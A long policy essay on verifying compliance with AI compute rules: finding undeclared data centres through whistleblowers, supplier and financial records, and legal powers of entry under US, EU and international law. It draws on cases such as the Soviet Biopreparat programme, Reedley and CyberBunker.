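The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how long a state can keep a very large secret. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing such weapons but has no verification system. A year later the government set up Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that developed weapons in secret. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts nearly 50 institutes and plants that worked on weapons under civilian cover, in addition to five military sites.

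The main secret was what people did inside the buildings. A presentation on the programme by CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, describes several levels of knowledge. Officially, an institute did civilian research, and about 15 per cent of the work really was civilian. Some people heard that it was working on defence against biological weapons. Only those with a special clearance officially knew that the work was offensive. At Vector, an institute with 4,200 staff, 30 people had that clearance.

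This greatly changes the result of the leak formula. If each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking per year, 4,200 people would produce about four leaks a year, while 30 people would produce one every 33 years. But more than 30 people had probably guessed the purpose of the work. Igor Domaradski, a senior Biopreparat scientist, remarked that only someone very naive could have failed to understand it. The rate of 1 in 1,000 may also be too high for a police state like the Soviet Union, where the KGB had two departments in every institute.

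Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had an offensive biological weapons programme well before anyone defected. *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002), a study by a British weapons inspector, recounts that an accidental release of anthrax at Sverdlovsk in 1979 had alerted them. By the mid-1980s Britain and the United States had a good deal of intelligence pointing to such a programme, but they still lacked evidence of its nature and scale credible enough to make their leaders act.

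Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. He described a network of secret laboratories with several thousand scientists and technicians, according to his obituary in the Guardian, Wright (2001), *Vladimir Pasechnik*. President George Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher then confronted the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

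Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected to the United States in 1992. In 1990 he had delivered a false official denial to the Soviet foreign ministry, where a deputy minister told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true." In *Biohazard*, Alibek writes that he gave US officials their first comprehensive picture of Biopreparat's work. His rank makes this plausible, although Pasechnik had already revealed enough to start a diplomatic confrontation.

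The defectors' knowledge had limits. Zilinskas (2016) notes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that outsiders' knowledge comes from people on the civilian side, and that even Biopreparat's managers lacked clearance to know about decisions at the top. None of the military officers who ran the programme has spoken about it except to deny that it existed or had an offensive purpose. CISSM also rejects Alibek's later claim about a long-range missile, which was absent from his original debriefings. An overseer should therefore check even a well-placed witness's account in detail.

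Gorbachev agreed in 1990 to let British and American experts visit Biopreparat sites. Negotiating the terms took so long that the institutes had time to clean up and prepare their stories. When the experts visited four institutes in January 1991, officials cited quarantine rules to keep them out of some laboratories. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted they were researching smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them. Kelly regards this as the most serious incident at that site, and it shows why inspectors should talk to technicians as well as directors.

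In September 1992 Russia agreed with Britain and the United States to accept visits to any non-military biological site. British and American teams visited four sites in 1993 and 1994 and found further signs of the old weapons programme at three of them, including provision for filling weapons. They could not fully explore neighbouring facilities, because Russia insisted on a legal definition of where each site ended.

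The visits confirmed much of what the defectors had said but did not produce a full account of the programme. Russia never let the inspectors into its military biological sites, and the process had collapsed by 1996. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises a book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, reports that outsiders still do not know what has happened inside the three military institutes.

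### What a whistleblower programme needs

Pasechnik had to leave his country to report what he knew. A whistleblower programme would ideally let people report safely without giving up so much. Hagen notes that the people who exposed Grimes's three secrets were mostly colleagues who had come across the wrongdoing but had not taken part in it. A programme should therefore be open to people who work near a secret as well as those involved in it.

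Baker and colleagues design their version for the hardest case, in which a state tries to stop its citizens from talking. Encrypted messages do not protect someone who works under cameras or whose computer the employer controls. They instead propose regular meetings in a building that the inspectors have secured. The employer would have to send relevant staff, and all visits would last equally long, so that a visit would not identify anyone as an informant.

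Inspectors could not meet every employee, since TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000. They would have to focus on the most relevant people and check that the employer had sent the right ones, for instance by comparing the names with published research. A domestic regulator that trusts its own courts could probably manage with an anonymous reporting line and strong protection against dismissal.

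Regular contact also helps because employees may not realise that something they know is important. A technician who knows that a building has four halls would see nothing wrong until an inspector showed her a declaration that listed only three. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees read the claims that concern their own work.

Inspectors can also learn from interviews with people who don't want to report anything. Employees covering something up have to keep their stories consistent, which gets harder as inspectors question more of them. Better lie detectors might help, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

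Rewards can make the personal risk more acceptable. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. Three people shared $83 million for exposing the misuse of customers' funds at Merrill Lynch, which settled for $415 million in 2016. If the same percentages applied to the maximum penalty under S.5054, someone who exposed a site that had gone unreported for a year could receive between $3.7 million and $11 million. To discourage false accusations, the overseer should pay only after independently confirming a report. When the violator is a state, there may be no fine to share, and an offer of asylum might matter more.

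The programme also needs a narrow scope to protect trade secrets. The employer and the overseer can agree in advance on what employees may report, such as an undeclared hall or a forbidden training run, and rule out handing over weights, data or code. They can also agree on what inspectors may ask, so that staff can tell the employer if an inspector asks for more. Companies are likely to insist on such limits. When Russian inspectors made return visits to the United States in 1994, the drug company Pfizer, worried about its commercial secrets, let them in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened.

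Even a well-designed programme may receive no reports if the operator confines the secret to a small, loyal and closely watched group. National intelligence agencies can search without the suspected state's cooperation, and they have often alerted the International Atomic Energy Agency to nuclear violations. Private groups sometimes help, as when Iranian exiles disclosed the Natanz enrichment plant in 2002. But outsiders may struggle to check an intelligence agency's claims, particularly if the agency will not reveal its source.

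### Whom the law protects

California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the authorities. Large developers must also give these employees an internal channel for anonymous reports. But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and most people who would know about a secret site have other jobs.

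The EU AI Act relies on the EU's general whistleblower directive of 2019, which since August 2026 has protected people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers current and former employees, the self-employed, and people who work for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. The European AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, also has an encrypted channel for anonymous reports.

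| Person making the report | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's employee responsible for safety risks | protected | protected |
| Developer's other employees | not protected | protected |
| Electrician working for the developer's contractor | not protected | protected |
| Technician employed by the developer's landlord | not protected | probably protected, as a supplier's worker |
| Neighbour who notices the site | not protected | not protected |

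California's general labour law fills part of the gap by protecting any employee who tells a government agency about a suspected breach of the law. It does not generally protect independent contractors, which seriously limits its use for finding sites, since contractors do much of the building and wiring. Edward Snowden, who exposed PRISM, was also a contractor.

A more basic problem is that both laws mainly protect people who report a breach or a danger, and neither requires developers to list their data centres. A technician who reports a large secret data hall may therefore not be reporting a breach, and so may not be protected. In Europe, a developer must notify the Commission about a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and a worker could report a failure to do so. But the worker would need to know about the training run, and an electrician probably would not.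 A duty to declare sites would therefore strengthen whistleblower protection, even without changes to its wording.

A discussion draft in the US Congress would extend the states' rules against retaliation to the whole country, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)*. If the draft copied California's definition of a covered employee, it would leave out the same people that California's law does.

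### Permits, purchases and accounts

Records can confirm or contradict what a witness says. If an electrician reports a 40 MW hall, the overseer can look for a building permit and an application for a grid connection of about that size. The officials who handled the application may know more than the file contains, but a non-disclosure agreement may stop them from sharing it.

Suppliers' records can expose discrepancies in what a company declares, because a data centre needs a lot of specialised equipment besides chips. For example, a manufacturer may have sold a company enough cooling equipment for 40 MW when the company's declared sites add up to only 15 MW. Wasil and colleagues suggest making the same comparison with customs data, where a surge in chip imports beyond the needs of a region's declared sites would be a warning sign. A similar comparison revealed the suspected diversion at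 Megaspeed.

An auditor can also check whether a company's spending fits its declared computing. At about $30,000 per chip, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would cost:

10,000 × $30,000 = $300 million

A year's electricity for these 15 MW of chips would cost around $10 million before cooling, assuming $80 per megawatt-hour, so the $300 million purchase of the chips would be much easier to spot than the power bills. Renting the chips at $2 an hour each would cost the company about $175 million a year. Either the purchase or the rent would stand out in a small firm's accounts, but it might not in a giant developer's, since even $300 million is less than a tenth of the cost of the Boyce campus. The 23 chips that an American house could power would cost about $690,000, which a billionaire could easily spend without anyone noticing.

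The stated purpose of the spending also matters. Baker and colleagues give the example of a major AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion on computing for weather simulations. The claim could be true, but an auditor would have good reason to ask for the results.

Banks could flag unusual payments, as they already do for money laundering. Wasil and colleagues describe a bribery case from the early 2010s in which one bank's report led to several arrests and the seizure of more than $100 million. But purchases of AI chips are usually lawful, so banks would also flag many ordinary customers. Their reports would be most useful to an overseer who could compare them with the registers of sites and chips.

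Records from different companies are harder to falsify than one company's accounts. A false invoice has to match the supplier's books and the carrier's delivery record, and the people who prepare the false papers are potential witnesses. Comparing records is much less effective for a state project, because one government may control the developer, the bank and the customs office. Foreign suppliers' records would then be the most valuable, because the government cannot easily alter them.

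## The legal right to enter offices, data centres and homes

An overseer may be nearly certain that a building holds undeclared chips, based on a witness, an application for a grid connection and invoices, and still have no right to go inside. Most owners let inspectors in when asked. If an owner refuses, the overseer needs a statute that grants a power of entry, and must use that power within constitutional limits. In the United States the main limit is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and requires probable cause for a warrant. In Europe it is Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and the home.

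### Business premises in the United States

The modern American rules on inspecting businesses began with *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), in which the Supreme Court held that officials need a warrant to enter the private parts of a business if the owner objects. Seattle had convicted Norman See for refusing to let a fire inspector into his locked warehouse without a warrant, and the Court overturned the conviction.

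*Camara v. Municipal Court*, a companion case about housing inspections, made such warrants fairly easy to get. Police seeking a warrant for an ordinary criminal search must show a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime. An inspector seeking an administrative warrant doesn't have to suspect the particular owner of anything, and only needs to show that the inspection is justified by reasonable standards, such as the age of the buildings in an area or the time since the last visit.

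*Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) applied this to workplaces. A federal safety agency sent an inspector to an electrical and plumbing firm in Pocatello, Idaho. Nobody had complained about the firm, which had come up in the agency's selection process, and its owner turned the inspector away. The Court struck down the part of the safety statute that allowed inspections without a warrant. The agency could get a warrant either by offering specific evidence of a violation or by showing that it had picked the firm under a general plan with neutral criteria. It could apply without telling the owner, so inspections could still be a surprise.

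Businesses in closely regulated industries have less protection from warrantless inspections. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police officers without a warrant checked the vehicles in a Brooklyn junkyard and found stolen ones. The Court allowed this because it considered junkyards closely regulated, and owners in such industries can expect less privacy. The government must still have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the statute must tell owners what to expect and limit inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

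The Court has kept this exception narrow. *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) concerned a city rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand. The majority said the Court had treated only four industries as closely regulated: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a junkyard. It declined to add hotels, and held that their owners were entitled to ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before facing a penalty for refusing it.

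### Which rule would fit an AI data centre

At present an AI data centre would almost certainly fall under the rule in *Barlow's*. It has to follow fire, building and pollution rules, but so do hotels, and the Court held in *Patel* that such general rules were not enough to exempt hotels from the *Barlow's* rule.

A licensing law could allow inspections without a warrant. In *United States v. Biswell* (1972), the Court reasoned that a firearms dealer who accepts a federal licence knows that the business will be inspected. Congress could argue that the same is true of a licensed frontier developer, and that its work is at least as dangerous as that of a junkyard, which can already be inspected without a warrant. But many data centres hold AI chips alongside the servers of banks and hospitals, whose owners have accepted no such licence. The government would also struggle to show that doing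 without warrants is necessary. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 servers, too many to remove in the time a judge takes to review an application. Someone could delete logs in minutes, but an inspector can deal with that risk by applying for the warrant in secret. Requiring an administrative warrant therefore looks like the better rule, even if Congress could lawfully avoid it.

The neutral-plan route works well for declared sites. The overseer could inspect every site above a certain size once a year, along with a random selection of smaller ones. The route could also help with undeclared sites if the plan covered every unregistered building that draws more than 10 MW. No court has ruled on such a plan for data centres, but it resembles the area inspections in *Camara*, and the overseer would not have to prove anything about a particular building.

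Without a plan, the overseer needs specific evidence, and a satellite detection alone would be weak. In the earlier example of an automated search, 475 of roughly 10,500 flagged buildings were AI data centres, so any one of them had a chance of about 4.5 per cent. Suppose that electricity records then show a steady load above 10 MW at 90 per cent of the AI data centres and 5 per cent of the other flagged buildings:

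AI data centres: 475 × 0.90 ≈ 428

Other buildings: 10,000 × 0.05 = 500

Chance for each remaining building: 428 ÷ 928 ≈ 46 per cent

American courts refuse to define probable cause as a percentage and don't require a probability above 50 per cent. A building with a 46 per cent chance of being a secret AI site would be a reasonable candidate for a warrant, especially if an electrician had also described the data hall. These figures are invented, but they show why an overseer should combine several kinds of evidence before going to a judge.

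In a leased hall, the landlord can let an inspector into the corridors and power rooms, but probably not into a tenant's locked cage. In *Stoner v. California* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a hotel clerk could not consent to a search of a guest's room. The inspector would do best to name both areas in the same application.

Records are easier to obtain than the right to enter a site. A regulator with subpoena power could demand a landlord's tenant list or a developer's chip inventory, as long as the recipient had a chance to object first. But someone hiding a cluster is unlikely to hand over an honest inventory, so a subpoena works better against the electricity company or the chip supplier.

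Other inspectors can already enter some AI sites. The Clean Air Act, for example, lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enter premises that have a source of pollution, which would include sites with gas turbines like those in Memphis. An inspector who is lawfully there may report anything in plain sight, but using a pollution inspection as an excuse to count chips would be much harder to defend.

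### Treaty inspectors

International inspectors, too, need a warrant in the United States if the owner refuses to let them in. According to the leading opinion in *Reid v. Covert* (1957), no agreement with a foreign country can free the government from the Constitution's limits. Congress followed this principle in its 1998 law carrying out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets international inspectors check chemical plants.

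For a routine inspection at a declared plant, the government can seek an administrative warrant for the international inspectors. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a suspected site, demanded by another party to a treaty. If the site's owner refuses, the Commerce Department's regulations call for a criminal warrant, which needs probable cause. An American judge would therefore require the most evidence for the sites the other country most wants to inspect. A rival government might have that evidence but not want to reveal how it got it.

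The convention's drafters expected this problem. Its rules require the greatest possible access to a challenged site but allow a state to take account of its constitutional obligations on searches and property. An AI treaty would need a similar clause, which would give other parties reason to worry. China could let inspectors into a private company without asking an independent court, while a judge in the United States might block a similar visit. But a government that controls its courts can also refuse inspectors whenever it likes. A treaty could reduce the imbalance by requiring licensed operators to consent to inspection in advance, although this would not cover unlicensed sites.

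### Looking at plants and homes from outside

Officials need no warrant for much of what they can see from the air. In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), Dow had refused the EPA a second inspection of its 2,000-acre plant in Midland, Michigan. The agency hired an aerial photographer instead of applying for a warrant. The photographer took pictures from as low as 1,200 feet with a precision mapping camera, and enlargements could show pipes and wires half an inch across. The Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that this was not a search.

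However, the majority suggested that surveillance with highly sophisticated equipment not generally available to the public, "such as satellite technology", might require a warrant. Anyone can now buy satellite images, so this reservation would be a weak objection to Epoch AI's methods, but it could still apply to a military satellite with much sharper cameras.

The Court was stricter about homes in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001). Federal agents suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana under lamps at his house in Oregon. They pointed a thermal camera at the building from a car and saw that the garage roof and one wall were unusually warm. A judge granted a warrant based on the scan, informants' tips and electricity bills, and the agents found more than 100 plants. The Court, again split five to four, held that the scan was a search. Officials need a warrant to learn details of a home with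 a device that the public does not generally use, if they could otherwise have learnt those details only by going inside.

A government would therefore have faced much less legal risk flying a thermal camera over the Memphis turbines than over a private estate. *Kyllo* leaves some uncertainty, because thermal cameras are now cheap and common and a court might decide that the public generally uses them. An overseer would be unwise to depend on that.

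Electricity records are less clearly protected. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled on smart meters that a public utility in Naperville, Illinois, used to record each home's electricity use every 15 minutes. The court held that collecting the data was a search because the readings could reveal what people did at home. It found the search reasonable because the city wanted the data to run its grid, not to prosecute anyone. A monthly total reveals much less about home life but would still show unusually high use. The American house described earlier would use about 35,000 kilowatt-hours a month if it ran its 48 kW supply at full load, nearly 40 times the national average.

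A judge would then ask what offence this suggested. Running 23 AI chips at home is legal, and of the thresholds above, only the draft treaty's limit of 16 chips would make it reportable. Without such a rule, the overseer could not get a warrant, however certain the evidence was. This seems proportionate to the danger, because a power to search homes for small clusters would intrude on many people, and frontier training cannot take place there anyway.

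Large estates are partly open to inspection under federal law. In *Oliver v. United States* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment protects a house and the area immediately around it but not open fields, even those behind fences and "No Trespassing" signs. Officers could probably walk across most of a 2,300-acre estate and look at a substation or a row of cooling units, though some state constitutions are stricter. They could not enter a shelter beneath the house without a warrant, an emergency or the owner's permission.

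### Searching managers' homes in the European Union

Under EU competition law (Regulation 1/2003), European Commission officials investigating cartels can make unannounced visits to a company's premises, read and copy its records, seal rooms and question staff. Article 21 also lets them look for records outside the office by searching "other premises", including the homes of directors, managers and other staff.

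To search a home, the Commission must reasonably suspect that business records relevant to a serious breach are kept there. It must also get approval from a judge in the country concerned, who checks that the search is neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge considers how serious the suspected breach is, how important the evidence is, how far the company is involved and how likely it is that the records are there. The judge may not demand the Commission's file or decide whether the inspection is necessary. Officials may enter the home and read and copy records, but they have no power to seal rooms or require explanations. The Commission first used this power, under Article 21, in 2007 against a marine hose cartel, and has rarely used it since.

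Such a power would suit AI oversight better than a power to search homes for chips. A researcher's laptop may show which cluster a training run used and who ordered the run. Someone running a secret project would also have good reason to keep its papers away from the office.

Human-rights law limits searches of offices as well as homes. In *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that a company's offices can count as its home under Article 8, and that French officials had breached the company's rights by seizing documents without a judge's prior approval. Prior approval is not an absolute requirement, however. In *Delta Pekárny v. Czech Republic* (2014), the court found a breach because competition officials had no warrant and no court had properly reviewed the inspection afterwards.

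Officials must also stick to the subject of the inspection. In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice annulled two Commission decisions against the German railway company Deutsche Bahn because the Commission had told its officials, before the first inspection, about a separate complaint that the inspection did not cover, and they then found documents about it. An AI inspector sent to count chips would similarly need a separate basis for looking into the company's pricing.

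### What the AI Act lets the Commission do

The Commission's new powers over AI give it much less authority to enter buildings. They took effect on 2 August 2026 and cover providers of general-purpose models. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand information, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

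Article 91 lets the Commission request documents and information from a provider. If these are not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. Article 93 lets it ask the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. None of the three articles gives officials a right to enter a building.

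The detailed rules come closest to giving access to the machines themselves. A draft would have let the Commission require access to model weights and "hosting infrastructure", as the law firm CMS noted, and MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* described this as a power to inspect them. The final regulation, in force since 10 August, covers the technical means by which providers must grant access, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. An evaluator with access to hosting infrastructure might log in to the servers that run a model and learn a good deal about them, but could do so without learning about a second hall next door. The regulation also only implements Articles 92 and 101, so it cannot create a right of entry that the Act lacks.

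European lawmakers had already written such a right into the Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms and lets the Commission enter their premises. A different part of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also provides a right of entry, though indirectly. If one company makes both a model and the product built on it, the AI Office has the powers of a market-surveillance authority over the product. Under EU product-safety law, those powers include carrying out unannounced inspections and entering business premises. They could help with a chatbot already on sale, but probably not with a model that nobody outside the company has seen.

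The larger gap is unreleased models, because the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers disagree about how much this exemption covers. A developer that trains a model in secret and uses it only internally could argue that most of the Act doesn't apply yet. For models already on the market before August 2025, the Commission's full powers start only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

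Staffing limits what the AI Office can do with any of these powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the planned budget and staff inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Adding physical inspections would require more people, with different skills.

### The bills in the US Congress

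*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills on frontier AI that were before Congress in early December 2026 and judges the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, the strongest. The Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deployed them, even internally. That would close the gap that the European exemption leaves for models a developer never sells.

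An evaluator with a desk at a developer's headquarters could test models and talk to staff every day without seeing the data centre, which may belong to another firm in another state. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes safety frameworks, incident reports and emergency powers but does not mention premises. The draft would also let the government limit the inputs to frontier development. If those inputs include computing power, officials would eventually have to check how much a company has. The final text should then give them the right to visit every place where the company runs its models, including leased data centres.

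The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. Schiff had earlier called independent monitors within AI companies one of the most promising suggestions in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). His bill relies on independent verification organisations rather than government testers, as Hashim and colleagues note. The approval requirement would put strong pressure on a company that wants to sell its model, but a developer that never releases one would not need to apply.

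The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists as pending in a House committee, would also use private verifiers. They would have access to a company's unredacted materials and records at any time, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which mentions no right to enter buildings. A verifier could ask for an inventory of data centres, but would mostly rely on the company's own records to check whether it was complete.

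That version would also miss some secretive developers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires a company to have a verifier only if it and its affiliates had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the previous three years. Companies in the lower tier, which starts at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending, must publish a safety framework and hire an auditor. A laboratory that spent $5 billion of its investors' money and sold nothing would fall below both tiers. It would still have to report serious incidents, but it would not need a verifier or an auditor. Congress could fix this by making spending alone sufficient.

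Senator Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency a covered model's weights, and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). The agency could test the model without visiting the developer, but would not learn where the developer had trained it or whether other models existed.

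| Measure | What outsiders would get | Places they could enter |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 to 93 | documents, model access, source code | none |
| SAFE AI Act draft | tests by government evaluators | developers' workplaces; no mention of data centres in the sponsors' statement |
| MONITOR Act | checks by independent verifiers, approval before release | no mention of premises in Hashim and colleagues' comparison |
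| FRONTIER Act, July version | records and materials at any time | none in the official summary |
| Secure AI Act | weights and software | none in King & Spalding's account |

All of these measures begin with a company that the government already knows about. Warner's other bill, S.5054, begins with buildings, but King & Spalding point out that it names no federal regulator to collect its penalties. States could choose to enforce it and to request further information. None of these measures clearly gives an official the right to enter and inspect an unlisted warehouse.

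### Reedley and Las Vegas

Local officials sometimes have a legal right to enter a building when national ones don't. In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, the code enforcement officer of Reedley, a small city in California, noticed a garden hose coming through the wall of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. The people inside let her in, and she found an unlicensed laboratory with refrigerators, medical test kits and about a thousand mice. Some containers had labels naming infectious diseases.

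Harper alerted other agencies. In March 2023, about two and a half months after she saw the hose, city, county and state officials searched the building with inspection warrants. The national public-health agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), sent a team in May. Officials finished removing the biological material in the summer, more than half a year after the discovery. Federal prosecutors later charged the operator, Jia Bei Zhu, with selling misbranded test kits and making false statements to regulators.

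The delay came mostly from uncertainty over who was responsible. The CDC's main licensing power covers a list of especially dangerous agents, and its team reported no evidence of them at the site. A House committee that investigated the case later criticised the agency for responding slowly to local officials and declining to test samples. Nobody had a general duty to find and inspect privately funded laboratories, much as nobody now has a duty to find AI data centres.

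Officials took much longer to find a house in Las Vegas. Local police and the FBI searched it with a warrant on 31 January 2026, after a tip about laboratory equipment and refrigerators in the garage. Investigators linked the house to Zhu, who was already in custody, and the police arrested the man who managed it. Nearly three years had passed since officials first searched the Reedley building under a warrant. Inspectors had known about the operator all that time, but an inspection warrant for one building gives no right to enter a person's other properties.

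An official with an ordinary job and no special equipment found the Reedley site, which is partly encouraging for an AI overseer. A building inspector is just as likely to notice heavy cables and new cooling units on a supposedly empty warehouse. But Harper could recognise a laboratory once she was inside, and she then had to persuade other agencies to act. An inspector who finds 200 servers in a warehouse would need to know which agency to call, and there is currently no obvious one.

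### CyberBunker

The German authorities easily found CyberBunker. In 2013 Herman-Johan Xennt, a Dutch businessman, bought a former military bunker in Traben-Trarbach and turned it into a data centre several storeys underground. He had run a similar business in a bunker in the Netherlands, where a fire in 2002 exposed a drug laboratory. The new site rented servers to customers who wanted secrecy, eventually including the operators of online drug markets.

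The state police became suspicious of Xennt's business and investigated it for nearly five years, using undercover officers and intercepting communications. On 26 September 2019 some 650 officers with judges' warrants raided the bunker and other properties. The police arrested several of the main suspects at a restaurant, away from the computers' controls, and seized hundreds of servers.

It took so long because renting out servers is legal and German law gives hosting companies considerable protection from liability for what their customers do. Prosecutors needed evidence that the people in the bunker knew about the crimes and had organised their business around them. In December 2021 a court in Trier convicted eight people of forming or belonging to a criminal organisation and sentenced Xennt to five years and nine months in prison. It acquitted them of assisting the customers' individual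 crimes because it was not convinced they had known about each one.

An underground data centre can therefore operate for six years at a site the police know about. The obstacle was the law, which gave nobody the power to inspect the bunker simply for being a large, secretive data centre. An AI law with a declaration duty and administrative warrants could have allowed a visit in the first year. Inspectors would have found servers, but they would still have needed evidence of what the customers were doing with them.

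### Privacy and the risk of abuse

A power to enter on weak grounds is easy to misuse. In August 2010 two inspectors checked a barbershop in Orlando, Florida, and found its licences in order. Two days later an inspector returned with a team of sheriff's deputies, some masked and in body armour. They sealed off the shop and handcuffed barbers while they checked the same licences again, and found no violations. In 2014, four years after the raid, a federal appeals court ruled that it was so plainly unreasonable that the deputies could not claim immunity from being sued.

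Officials would be more tempted to misuse inspection powers at an AI company than at a barbershop. A government could repeatedly send inspectors to a developer that had criticised it, or pass what they learnt to a favoured rival. The National Security Agency, which would receive models under Warner's Secure AI Act, also breaks into foreign computer systems, so a developer might reasonably wonder whether the agency would use its weights only for testing.

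A data centre also holds information about people unconnected to the investigation. Customers ask AI models about their health and legal problems, and copying a server's disks could collect thousands of these conversations. An inspector counting the chips in a hall does not need them. The warrant should list the questions the visit is meant to answer and bar officials from copying customer data unless a judge separately approves it.

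The emergency orders in the July FRONTIER Act have safeguards that could also work for powers of entry. The orders would let the Commerce Department stop work on a dangerous model, but a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless officials made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing where the government would have to justify the order, and Congress would receive a copy of every order. A law on site inspections could put an expiry date on every warrant, let the owner challenge it afterwards and require the overseer to publish how many warrants it sought and how many of them judges refused.

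The legal standard for entering a home should be higher than for entering a data centre. Article 21 is a reasonable model, but an AI law should let the judge see the evidence behind the suspicion. The law should keep Article 21's limit to serious breaches, such as a hidden training run, so that a late registration form could not justify a home search. An overseer would lose some cases under this standard, including some where a developer had taken the records home. But a cloud provider, bank or supplier has copies of most of those records, and an official can usually get them there without entering a home.

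## Reaching sites in other countries

An American or European warrant has no legal force abroad. International law lets a state make rules for its own companies wherever they operate, but its officials may not enter a building in another country without that country's consent. The host country can consent to a single visit or agree to visits in advance in a treaty.

The US government can order an American company to report on its data centre in Malaysia, and fine it at home if it refuses. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can also make US cloud providers hand over data they control, wherever it is stored. But the host country may forbid the company to comply. China's Data Security Law bars organisations from giving foreign law enforcement any data stored in China without official approval, so a company with servers there could break one country's law by following the other's.

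Pressure can sometimes persuade a country to admit foreign inspectors. For more than a decade China refused to let American regulators inspect the Chinese firms that audit companies listed in New York. A 2020 US law threatened to remove those companies from American stock exchanges, and in 2022 China let the inspectors examine the auditors' files in Hong Kong. A country that controls the supply of AI chips has similar leverage over a host country that wants to buy more.

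### Host, owner, operator, supplier and customer

Each government with a tie to a foreign site can influence it in a different way. An example is the largest site used by Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company with the unexplained gap in its chip count. The table draws on Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital's data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026) and The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*.

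| Role | Who | Country | What its government could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | – | Malaysia | enter and inspect the building |
| Landlord's owner | Bain Capital | United States | question the owner, demand records |
| Operator of the servers | Megaspeed, until early 2026 | Singapore | search its office, question its managers |
| Chip designer | Nvidia | United States | demand sales records, stop further sales |
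| Customers | apparently Chinese companies | China | ask what they ran |

Only Malaysia could send someone into the hall without asking another government, but it had the least reason to do so because the export rules at issue were American.

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, estimated how often a foreign government might have leverage over a site through the company that runs it. They catalogued 775 data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth a total of $360 billion, and recorded each operator's nationality where they could find it.

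| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% |
| Company from the host country (other than China) | 10% | 11% |
| Company from another country | 12% | negligible |
| None identified | 53% | 36% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects but nearly half by value, so the United States has a legal claim over much of the world's large-scale computing, even outside its borders. A data centre in another country may therefore be subject to US authority as well as that of the local overseer.

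The last row matters most for finding unmonitored sites. For more than half of the projects, a government would have to identify the operator before questioning it. The percentages are rough. The researchers stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before the largest Gulf projects, and counted planned sites along with finished ones. They also think they undercounted Chinese operators. Richardson and colleagues add that a legal claim gives a government control only if it can enforce the claim or the company cooperates.

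### How an end-use check works

American officials can see inside foreign AI sites mainly through end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be and are being used as promised.

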